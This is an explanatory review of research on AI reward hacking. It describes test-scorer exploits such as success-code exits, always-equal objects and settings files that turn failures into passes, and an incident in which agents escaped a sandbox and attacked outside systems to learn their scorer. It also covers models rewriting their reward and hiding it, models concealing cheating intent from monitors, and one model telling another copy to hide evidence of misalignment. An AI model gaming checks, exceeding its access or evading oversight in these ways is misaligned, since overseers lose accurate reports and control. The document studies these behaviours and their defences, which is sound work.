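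The scorer used a standard Python testing program, which ran each submission and loaded any extra files included with it. A submission could therefore interfere with its own test. It could end the testing program early with a success code, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or include a settings file that reported failures as passes. A stricter scorer, not used in training, ran each solution separately to check whether it worked.

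In one version of the experiment, the instructions described all three loopholes and added one of five messages. The most permissive message asked the model to hack, while the strictest called hacking undesirable and said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. Under every message, all four models passed the ordinary scorer more and more often, while their success under the stricter scorer stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed the hacking and reduced it modestly, but did not prevent it.

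These prohibitions were unlikely to work because the training rewarded the models for breaking them. A passing submission earned 4 points, whether or not it was honest, plus up to 1 point for the format of the reasoning. The models could rarely solve the problems, so hacking was almost the only way to earn the 4 points. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, stricter instructions worked well on short problems because the models were not being rewarded for breaking them.

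In the other version, the models read invented documents about the testing environment before reinforcement learning began, and their later instructions didn't mention hacking. All four again learned to hack, although the documents described such shortcuts as misaligned.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained under the strictest message still recognised the loopholes as hacks. It identified them correctly in multiple-choice questions, but when asked about the same trick as something it was considering itself, it more often described the trick as a way to prevent reward hacking. The model didn't consistently apply what it had learned about hacks to its own behaviour. This is more direct evidence against automatic self-correction than o3's answers, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

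An agent can also learn an exploit from another agent's submissions. Hu and colleagues showed other models up to ten passing submissions from an agent that had learned to hack, then gave them new problems. After seeing ten submissions that used the settings-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9 percent of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Submissions from agents that had only read the documents, or had only been through reinforcement learning, caused almost no hacking. This suggests that an agent needed both the documents and the reinforcement learning for its hacks to spread to other models.

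Hu and colleagues derive a condition for an exploit to keep spreading as each agent learns from the one before. Each agent sees k passing submissions. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it hacks when exactly one of them is a hack, and $u_0$ the chance that it passes when none of them is. If only a small fraction x of the submissions are hacks, the chance of seeing one is about kx, so about $k\theta_1 x$ of the next agent's attempts will be hacks. Dividing by the share of attempts that pass gives the growth factor

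$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

The exploit spreads if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose agents see five submissions and copy a single hack 10 percent of the time. If they solve 80 percent of problems without help from hacks, the factor is about 0.6 and honest solutions gradually replace the exploit. If they solve only 30 percent, the factor is about 1.7 and the exploit spreads. The formula assumes that agents never invent the hack themselves and that each agent sees a random selection of submissions.

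### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", data proving it had got in. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

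*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents did it. Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents exchanged on an improvised message board.

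ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. Agents given such targets began looking for another way to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. But they had also read the benchmark's published paper, and inferred from it that the scorer would check their records and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the flags the agents could already calculate would have passed.

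The agents spent much of the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that might reveal more about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues judge that the main motive was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

OpenAI has explained the models' actions more generally as attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Small (2026), in *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were searching online for answers to cheat, which it calls reward hacking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also discusses the incident under reward hacking, which it calls a common problem in training and evaluations.

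In each of these accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test by illegitimate means, but the accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the sequence of events better, because agents that could already calculate their flags had little use for more answers but did need to know whether the scorer would accept those flags.

Wanting a higher score explains only part of what the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Some of these volunteers already thought their own score was lost, because their records showed that they had seen a calculated flag. Other agents joined the attack because they thought it would help their peers, although their recorded reasoning shows they knew it was unethical and outside their task. One researcher noted that these agents had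 been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this behavior.

The investigation was limited because Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the participants in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

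The incident also had no comparison group of agents that could read the scoring code. If the agents had been able to read it, they would probably have submitted their calculated flags straight away and had no reason to attack Hugging Face for information about the scorer. Hiding the code may have prevented this simple cheat but given the agents a reason for the attack, which was much worse.

### Keeping the agent from learning how it is scored

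Amodei and colleagues' suggestion of keeping an agent from understanding how its reward is generated is called adversarial blinding. It goes further than hiding a file. During training, a second network tries to work out some fact about the reward process from the agent's internal state, and the agent loses points whenever the second network succeeds. In simplified form, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, I(Z;M)$$

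where J(π) is its expected reward, Z is its internal state, M describes how the reward is computed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mutual information I measures how much Z reveals about M.

The penalty does nothing if the scorer never changes, because M is then a constant and the mutual information is zero. So the designers would have to train the agent under many different scorers. For example, the mine's owners might reward the robot by weight on some days and by ore content on others, without letting it learn which. That could help, because the robot would have to find behaviour that scores well under both. But owners who can measure ore content for training could also use that measurement in the reward.

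Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, because programmers legitimately use tests to learn what the software should do. Removing the knowledge that a model exploits would probably impair it more, because the models in Hu and colleagues' experiment exploited facts about software testing that a good programmer needs to know. Similarly, a mining robot that couldn't represent scales might not be able to deliver its ore to one.

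A capable agent may also work out the scorer from other clues. The ExploitGym agents reconstructed most of their scorer from a published paper and some experiments. They got one important detail wrong, which kept them from using their flags for a while, but a designer can't rely on agents making such mistakes.

The mining robot shows how little secrecy achieves when the agent still receives its score. Suppose the owners hide the scoring program but tell the robot its total after every shift. The robot has the complex reward, earns 120 points a shift by intended mining, and wonders whether waste rock would count as ore. If only weight counts, a shift of hauling waste earns 340 points. If the scale checks ore content, it earns −60, because the robot still pays for energy and damage. A trial therefore costs 180 points if the robot is wrong and gains 220 points in every remaining shift if it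 is right. With N shifts left, including the trial, a robot that maximises its score will try the waste rock if the probability p that only weight counts satisfies

$$220\,N\,p > 180\,(1-p)$$

With 100 shifts left, the robot will try to exploit the score if it thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that only weight counts. With one shift left, it needs to be at least 45 percent sure. The 45 percent threshold also applies if the owners withhold the score until the job is over, because the robot can't learn from a trial and has to choose one plan for every shift. Withholding the score would protect the owners better than hiding the program, but the robot would also lose the feedback it needs to get better at mining.

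Removing write access to the tests hurts performance much less than hiding them. In *ImpossibleBench*, models did as well on solvable tasks with read-only tests as with full access. Zhong et al. and Khalifa et al. both recommend keeping the scorer where the agent can't edit it. That would stop the robot from raising its payment per tonne, but the robot could still see that the scale checks only weight.

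## Do more capable agents exploit more, and does it grow into tampering?

A more capable agent is better at finding exploits, but it is also better at doing the job honestly, so it needs them less. The invented numbers below show how these two effects can combine. Each agent cheats if it cannot solve a task honestly, finds an exploit and is willing to use it. Every agent is willing half the time.

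| Agent | Solves the task honestly | Finds an exploit | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Middling | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Strong | 95% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Strong, with harder tasks | 30% | 100% | 35% |

Cheating first rises with capability, then nearly disappears, and returns when the strong agent faces harder tasks. The train puzzles fit the drop in the middle, since the full GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than GPT-5 nano. But real agents sometimes cheat before they are stuck, and training can change how willing they are to do so.

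### The effect of reasoning training

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied its effect in eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want.

| Setting | What counts as exploitation |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the feedback link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
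| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a different product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that demands a wrong answer |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer because the grader will reward it |
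| Multiple choice between two actions | Choosing the misaligned action because it earns high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, the rate is the difference between two percentages. For example, a model that withholds the link from 30 percent of rude customers and 10 percent of friendly ones has a rate of 20 percent.

The researchers compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reasoning training. Exploitation rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. These increases are relative, so the 56 percent rise from DeepSeek's V3 to its R1 would turn a rate of 20 percent into about 31 percent. The smallest rise was in a pair of OLMo 3 models, where the earlier model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning.

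On average, exploitation roughly quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43 percent in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that this is because much reasoning training uses coding problems. The models may have learned to exploit tests there or picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the leading commercial models' training. Part of the increase also comes from greater ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in complicated settings such as data entry to have a chance to cheat.

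Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error ranges overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models cheated at least as often as they did at high effort.

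The developer made a large difference. Grok 4, from xAI, exploited the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. This ranking may not hold for newer models, since many of those tested date from 2025, though the paper appeared in May 2026.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much wider gap within the DeepSeek family. The exploit rate was 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, the model that learned to reason from a short rule-based reward. The models share an architecture and initial training, but everything after that differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

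Thaman's tasks all had honest solutions, so agents didn't exploit only as a last resort. In one task, o3 had to search a large log for certain entries, which takes about eight steps. It found a file belonging to the grader and copied the answers in two steps. Difficulty also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on the standard tasks, and Thaman reports that models with rates near zero exploited more on harder variants. A low rate may therefore mean only that the tasks were easy enough for that model.

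### Newer models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating on hacking tasks, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the task's rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the frequency didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

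| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both cheated less than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs, and if AISI ran the other models about as often, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. The six-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance. AISI concludes that cheating depends on training methods, including training meant to make models behave well, as well as on raw capability. It treats all the rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

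*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds mixed results. It reports that the software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* found the opposite pattern, with more capable models showing smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results. The GPT and Claude exceptions also suggest that a developer's methods can matter more than capability.

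Rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Rogero cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack tasks in about 80 percent of its attempts on an early version of one benchmark, although older Claude models had the lowest rates in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judged 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. A benchmark that plants shortcuts in every task will find more cheating than one where the agent has to look for them.

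The evidence that exploits are becoming more sophisticated is clearer. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while answering research questions on the web, sometimes worked out which benchmark the questions came from and tried to find and decode the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, argues that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, even one inclined to try them. In one example, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a strong chess program and sometimes replaced it with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. Because of this growing sophistication, the harm could increase even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

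### Measuring a model that cheats

Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day.

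In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

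| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

How researchers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent (40 out of 70) if the researchers exclude those attempts. The time horizon is below the length of these tasks under the first method and above it under the other two.

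None of the three methods shows how the model would have done without cheating. Counting every cheat as a failure underestimates a model that could have solved some of those tasks. Excluding the cheats assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

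METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. From other benchmark scores and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

A model's measured capability can depend on how its cheating is scored, which makes it harder to say whether more capable models cheat more. By METR's usual method, Sol looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol appears far more capable than either. The choice of test also matters, since Sol set METR's record for cheating but cheated slightly less than GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests.

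### From small exploits to tampering

Some of these exploits are already tampering in a limited sense. When o3 falsified the timer in a METR task, it changed the measurement that determined its score. But a finished model's test score isn't the reward it was trained on. An agent that interfered with its own training reward would be much closer to the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether exploitation grows into tampering. They trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, starting with insincere flattery. In a later task, the model could edit a checklist to make it look as if it had completed work it hadn't done. In the final test, the model could change the code that defined its own reward, though nothing in its earlier training had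 rewarded it for doing so.

DailyAI's *AI models can cheat, lie, and game the system for rewards* reports that the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In some cases it also edited the code that checked whether anyone had altered the reward function. It hid its tampering seven times.

This was rare, but it shows that a model can go from flattery to rewriting its reward without being trained on the last step. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a behaviour that occurs only rarely. In the REINFORCE example, the push towards tampering would be roughly 14 times as strong at this rate as at one shift in 10,000. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would tamper in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the sequence to lead towards tampering.

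How a model explores during training also affects whether it learns to tamper. *Honesty to Subterfuge* trained models on a similar sequence of tasks using two methods with the same budget of generated text. One method gave the model a single attempt at a task at a time. The other let it make several attempts in a row, so it could see what had failed and try something else. Only models trained by the second method overwrote their own reward function. With single attempts, two of the three training runs stalled at an earlier stage, in which the model had to edit a scoring rubric.

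Newer models have also tried to reach systems outside their assigned task. When AISI accidentally set one model an impossible hacking task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. METR also reports that in some incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. These cases are more elaborate than the 2024 ones, but they don't show whether tampering has become more common.

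### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking may also lead to misbehaviour that has nothing to do with a score. When a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in unrelated situations, researchers call this emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding environments from the company's real training. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The Anthropic researchers first gave a model information about possible exploits, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where those exploits worked. After the model learned to hack, they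 tested it on unrelated tasks.

According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased a model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in casual chats could have thought the problem was solved.

When the training instructions presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but did not become more broadly misaligned. This technique, called inoculation prompting, involves asking for the exploit during training so that the model doesn't learn it as misconduct. The mining robot's owners could similarly tell the robot to test the scale for flaws by hauling waste rock. They would still reward it for hauling waste rock, but it would be following their instructions rather than deceiving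 them.

Rogero notes that the technique has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model could then pass ordinary tests but misbehave when something in its situation resembles its training.

### Attempts to replicate the result

Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All four models learned to hack when their instructions described the exploits but told the models not to use them. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, though. The most misaligned models from these runs had average misalignment rates between 4 and 6.4 percent across the six tests.

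When the models learned about the exploits only from documents, the highest average was 12.8 percent, for a small Olmo model. One test accounted for 10.8 of those 12.8 points. In that test, a trading assistant can gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules, and the model did so 65 percent of the time. It averaged 2.4 percent on the other five tests.

The documents may themselves have contributed to the misbehaviour. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such rise. The two GPT-OSS models didn't learn to hack from documents alone. The larger one learned to hack when it also received the instructions, but its misalignment score fell, so learning to hack doesn't always make a model worse in other ways.

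Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a result closer to Anthropic's with Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on impossible programming problems like those in *ImpossibleBench*. Misalignment rose only in training runs where the model learned to hack. Inoculation prompting also worked. The instructions said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained this way still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

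Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In the discussion of their post, they agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made that result hard to interpret. If a model rarely misbehaves, the technique has little to prevent.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking and defended that view in debates. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest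 scores only once in 126 times.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misalignment. In another test, documents did link hacking to particular ethical views, perhaps because the model had no earlier association to overcome. These results come from one model, but they suggest that a model's statements about hacking poorly predict what it will learn from hacking.

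### Evidence about what the agents want

These experiments give some support to the view that agents seize their reward. Denison and colleagues' model rewrote its reward function without being trained to do so, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outside systems partly to learn about their scorer. But none of these agents gained lasting control of its reward, which Cohen and colleagues predict a sufficiently advanced agent would do. The cases show only that models will sometimes tamper when it helps them pass a task.

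Inoculation prompting fits Turner's view that reward isn't what agents want. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with and without the inoculating instructions earned reward through the same kinds of hacks, yet they behaved differently afterwards. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, a model that hacks with permission should learn something different from one that hacks against its users' wishes. A simple desire for reward wouldn't explain why the models behaved differently, or why a model would frame a colleague in a test that gives no reward for it.

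The increase in exploitation outside coding is harder to interpret. Reasoning training may teach models to seek high scores in general, which Turner accepts could happen with varied training. But models could also have become more persistent or better at noticing loopholes. In most of these tasks, the instructions are to pass tests or reach a target, so a model that seeks reward behaves much like one that follows its instructions too literally.

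An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separates the two more directly. As Rogero describes it, the researchers fine-tuned o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading algorithm would reward. They then tested it on cases where human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. This counts against the prediction that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking, at least for this model. It doesn't show that o3 would seize control of the grader, since a model can seek a high score without trying to do that.

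## Can loopholes be closed as fast as agents find them?

Developers who discover that a reward is flawed can repair it, limit how hard the agent optimises it, or try to control what the agent learns from cheating. All three approaches can work with an imperfect reward, as long as it makes honest work more attractive than the exploits the agent can find.

### Repairing each loophole

Once designers know about a loophole, they can usually rule it out. If the mine's owners measured the ore content of each load, the robot would lose 60 points a shift by hauling waste rock, rather than gain 340. Helff and colleagues made a similar fix by renaming the trains before checking an answer.

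Developers also have strong reasons to fix loopholes. Customers have no use for software that passes its tests but doesn't work, and training a model on tasks it can cheat at wastes computing power. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers have described efforts to prevent reward hacking during training on coding tasks and to reduce it in released models.

Designers can automate part of the search for flaws by using agents' skill at exploiting scorers, which can help them find a flaw before other agents exploit it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for ways to cheat on a benchmark.

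Cheats can also be fairly easy to recognise afterwards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems with tests they could edit or copy answers from. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting the unambiguous cheats, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

### Why patches may fall behind

Sceptics reply that an agent cheats because cheating earns the highest score available, and that after a patch it will look for the next highest. The number of possible plans also grows with the agent's tools and working time. An agent with ten possible actions has 100,000 plans of five steps and 10 billion plans of ten steps. If one plan in a million were an exploit, the five-step task would probably contain none and the ten-step task about 10,000. People can't examine that many by hand, and each generation of models searches harder.

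This calculation overstates the difficulty, because one repair can remove a whole class of plans. Making a test file read-only, for example, blocks every plan that edits it. Patching falls behind only if new classes of exploit keep appearing, which becomes more likely as agents get more tools. OpenAI's agents found an unusual class of exploit when they attacked another company to get information about their scorer.

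Designers could also train the scorer to catch the agent's latest exploits, so that both improve together. But the agent can try out ideas on the scorer as often as training allows, while the scorer depends on people to settle unclear cases. Wang and colleagues warn that the two can end up sharing blind spots. For example, the scorer might write plausible tests that the agent passes, even though both ignore part of the specification.

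The Hugging Face incident had simpler causes, though. Any competent judge would have known that breaking into another company was wrong, but the score did not reflect this. Many of the targets were probably impossible to break into by the specified route, and the agents apparently had no way to report this.

### Appeals, confessions and audits

One proposal for handling such cases borrows from the legal system:

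1. During a task, the agent can appeal if it thinks the task is impossible or the scorer is wrong. It must attach evidence that a judge can check, such as proof that a file is missing.
2. After the task, the scorer looks for cheating while the agent separately writes a confession. The agent earns reward for an accurate confession even if it admits to cheating.
3. A more powerful judge settles any disagreement between the two, with a person as the last resort. It also audits a random sample of cases in which neither reported anything.
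4. Confirmed exploits go into an archive that the scorer uses to write new tests.

An agent might appeal whenever a task was hard. To discourage this, it must state the probability q that its appeal will succeed, and it loses (q − y)² points, where y is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the real chance of success is p, the average loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when q equals p. If the mining robot claims a 90 percent chance for an appeal that really has a 30 percent chance, it loses 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.21 if it gives the right figure. However, an agent that never appeals loses nothing, so the designers would also have to plant some impossible tasks and penalise the agent for not reporting them.

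Evidence supports some parts of this system. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could ask for a person to intervene. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe training models to admit when a cue in a question has influenced their answer. For example, the cue might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, when the scorer rewards A even if it is wrong. The trained models still learned to exploit such cues, but they almost always admitted it, while models without this training usually hid it.

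The complete system is still a proposal, and an agent that could forge the judges' messages would escape it. It is also a far more complex reward function than the one it replaces, though the added complexity comes from independent checks rather than more terms in a sum. The system could handle a reward with many terms, since the agent can appeal against any of them, but the judges would have more to check. Reading the scorer would help the agent less than usual if it couldn't see the archive or the next round of tests.

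### Penalising or discarding detected cheats

In December 2025, researchers compared several remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using medium and hard programming problems. The scorer called a function named `run_tests()`, which the model could overwrite by defining its own version. The instructions included the function's name but not the fact that it could be overwritten. A solution that passed earned 3 points, plus half a point for correct formatting.

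Before training, the model cheated in 0.09 percent of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every unprotected run, and by the end of training it cheated in about 79 percent of answers. Copies trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

The researchers then added detectors. A perfect detector used the full set of correct tests, a probe checked the model's internal activity for signs of cheating, and a language model acted as judge. When a detector flagged an answer, the researchers either subtracted 3 points or discarded the answer so that it had no direct effect on training. They tested each combination of detector and method in three runs.

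| Detector | Flagged answers penalised | Flagged answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | 0% cheating | One of three runs learned to cheat |
| Language-model judge | Cheating reduced | Two of three runs learned to cheat |

With the perfect detector, both methods also produced models that were better at coding than models trained without the loophole. The researchers didn't expect this and couldn't fully explain it. Less accurate detectors led to worse coding performance. The language-model judge caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the cheats but was right only about half the time overall, because it flagged so many honest answers. With equally accurate detectors, discarding flagged answers harmed performance slightly less than penalising them.

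Discarding answers that cheated did not stop the model from overwriting the test function, because some answers did this while also solving the problem correctly. Those answers still earned reward, which reinforced the overwriting. When a poor detector discarded too many answers, the few cheats it missed had more influence on training because fewer answers remained.

Penalties can fail because missed cheats still pay. A caught cheat earned 0.5 points and a missed one 3.5, so with 90 percent detection a cheat earned 0.8 points on average. An honest failure earned at most 0.5. More generally, suppose the detector catches a share d of cheats, wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, and subtracts P points each time. On a problem the model can't solve, cheating stops paying only if

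$$(d-f)\,P > 3$$

If d is 90 percent and f is 10 percent, the penalty must exceed 3.75 points. If f rises to 50 percent, the penalty must exceed 7.5 points, and half of all correct solutions will incur it. This helps explain why an inaccurate detector can stop cheating and still spoil the training. A smaller penalty is enough for problems the model sometimes solves, because training compares each answer with the average and honest successes raise that average.

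Inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the cheat, gave only modest and unreliable protection against cheating itself. When the researchers removed the permission, models from some training runs rarely cheated, while models from others cheated almost every time. The most protective wording also reduced coding performance the most.

This test covered only one small model and one loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carry cheating from one coding problem to another much more readily than Qwen 3 models, which tend not to. Cheating might therefore be harder to detect in other models.

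Because a detector judges behaviour, the number of reward terms affects it less than the number of ways to cheat. However, the penalty must exceed the cheat's total reward across all the terms. Read access is a greater threat, because an agent that can read the detector's instructions can look for cheats they don't cover. Even without reading them, models in this experiment may have learned to evade detection. In the runs where models learned to cheat, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers.

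### When the model stops stating its intention

Reasoning models often write down that they intend to cheat, so developers can penalise them for saying so. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained with such a penalty can learn to leave the intention out of its written reasoning and keep cheating. Developers then lose one way of detecting the cheating.

The written reasoning may therefore be more useful if developers monitor it but don't reward or penalise it. Penalising certain statements gives an agent a reason to omit them, however many terms the reward has. An agent that can read the scorer and see the penalty would have an even more direct reason. In November 2026, Redwood Research said in a post that it didn't understand whether Google DeepMind intentionally trains on its models' written reasoning.

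### Limiting the optimiser

Laidlaw and colleagues limit the damage a flawed reward can do by penalising an agent for straying from familiar behaviour. But Golechha and colleagues found that a similar penalty, a strong one for departing from an earlier model, was associated with more unfaithful reasoning, in which the written explanation that developers monitor doesn't match what the model does.

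Developers could instead keep reward maximisation out of the final model. They would use reinforcement learning only to produce records of attempts, and have judges label each record with its reward and whether the agent cheated. They would then train a fresh model to produce the kind of attempt a label describes. Users could ask it for honest work, or for less than the highest reward.

The labels would have to be accurate, since even the few unlabelled cheats in *Countdown-Code*'s training examples had a large effect.

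Both methods work on behaviour, so they can be used with a reward of any length. They can also help when the agent reads its scorer, as long as the behaviour it imitates doesn't exploit what the scorer reveals, so a model that already cheats some of the time is a poor reference.

### A harmless outlet for reward-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that training may reward some cheating and proposes a way to control which motive the cheating strengthens. The name comes from the channels that carry excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a high score on its current task, by whatever criteria they give it. Cheating during training should then strengthen this limited desire rather than a desire for power or a general tendency to misbehave.

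When the model goes into use, the developers tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Cheating then can't raise its score, so its other motives decide what it does. Suppose the mining robot ranks plans by their score plus a tenth of their value to the owners, and the owners value a shift of intended mining at 200 points and waste rock at zero. When the score depends on the plan, waste rock ranks higher, with 340 points to 140 for intended mining. If the owners guarantee 1,000 points for any plan, intended mining ranks higher, with 1,020 points to 1,000.

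The main risk is that the desire for score will displace the good motives. If the robot no longer cared about the owners, both plans would rank equally at 1,000 and it would have no reason to mine ore. Developers might not notice during training, because a model that wants only a high score would also behave well in any exercise that rewards good behaviour. The model might also learn to cheat by reflex, and then satisfying its desire for score wouldn't stop it.

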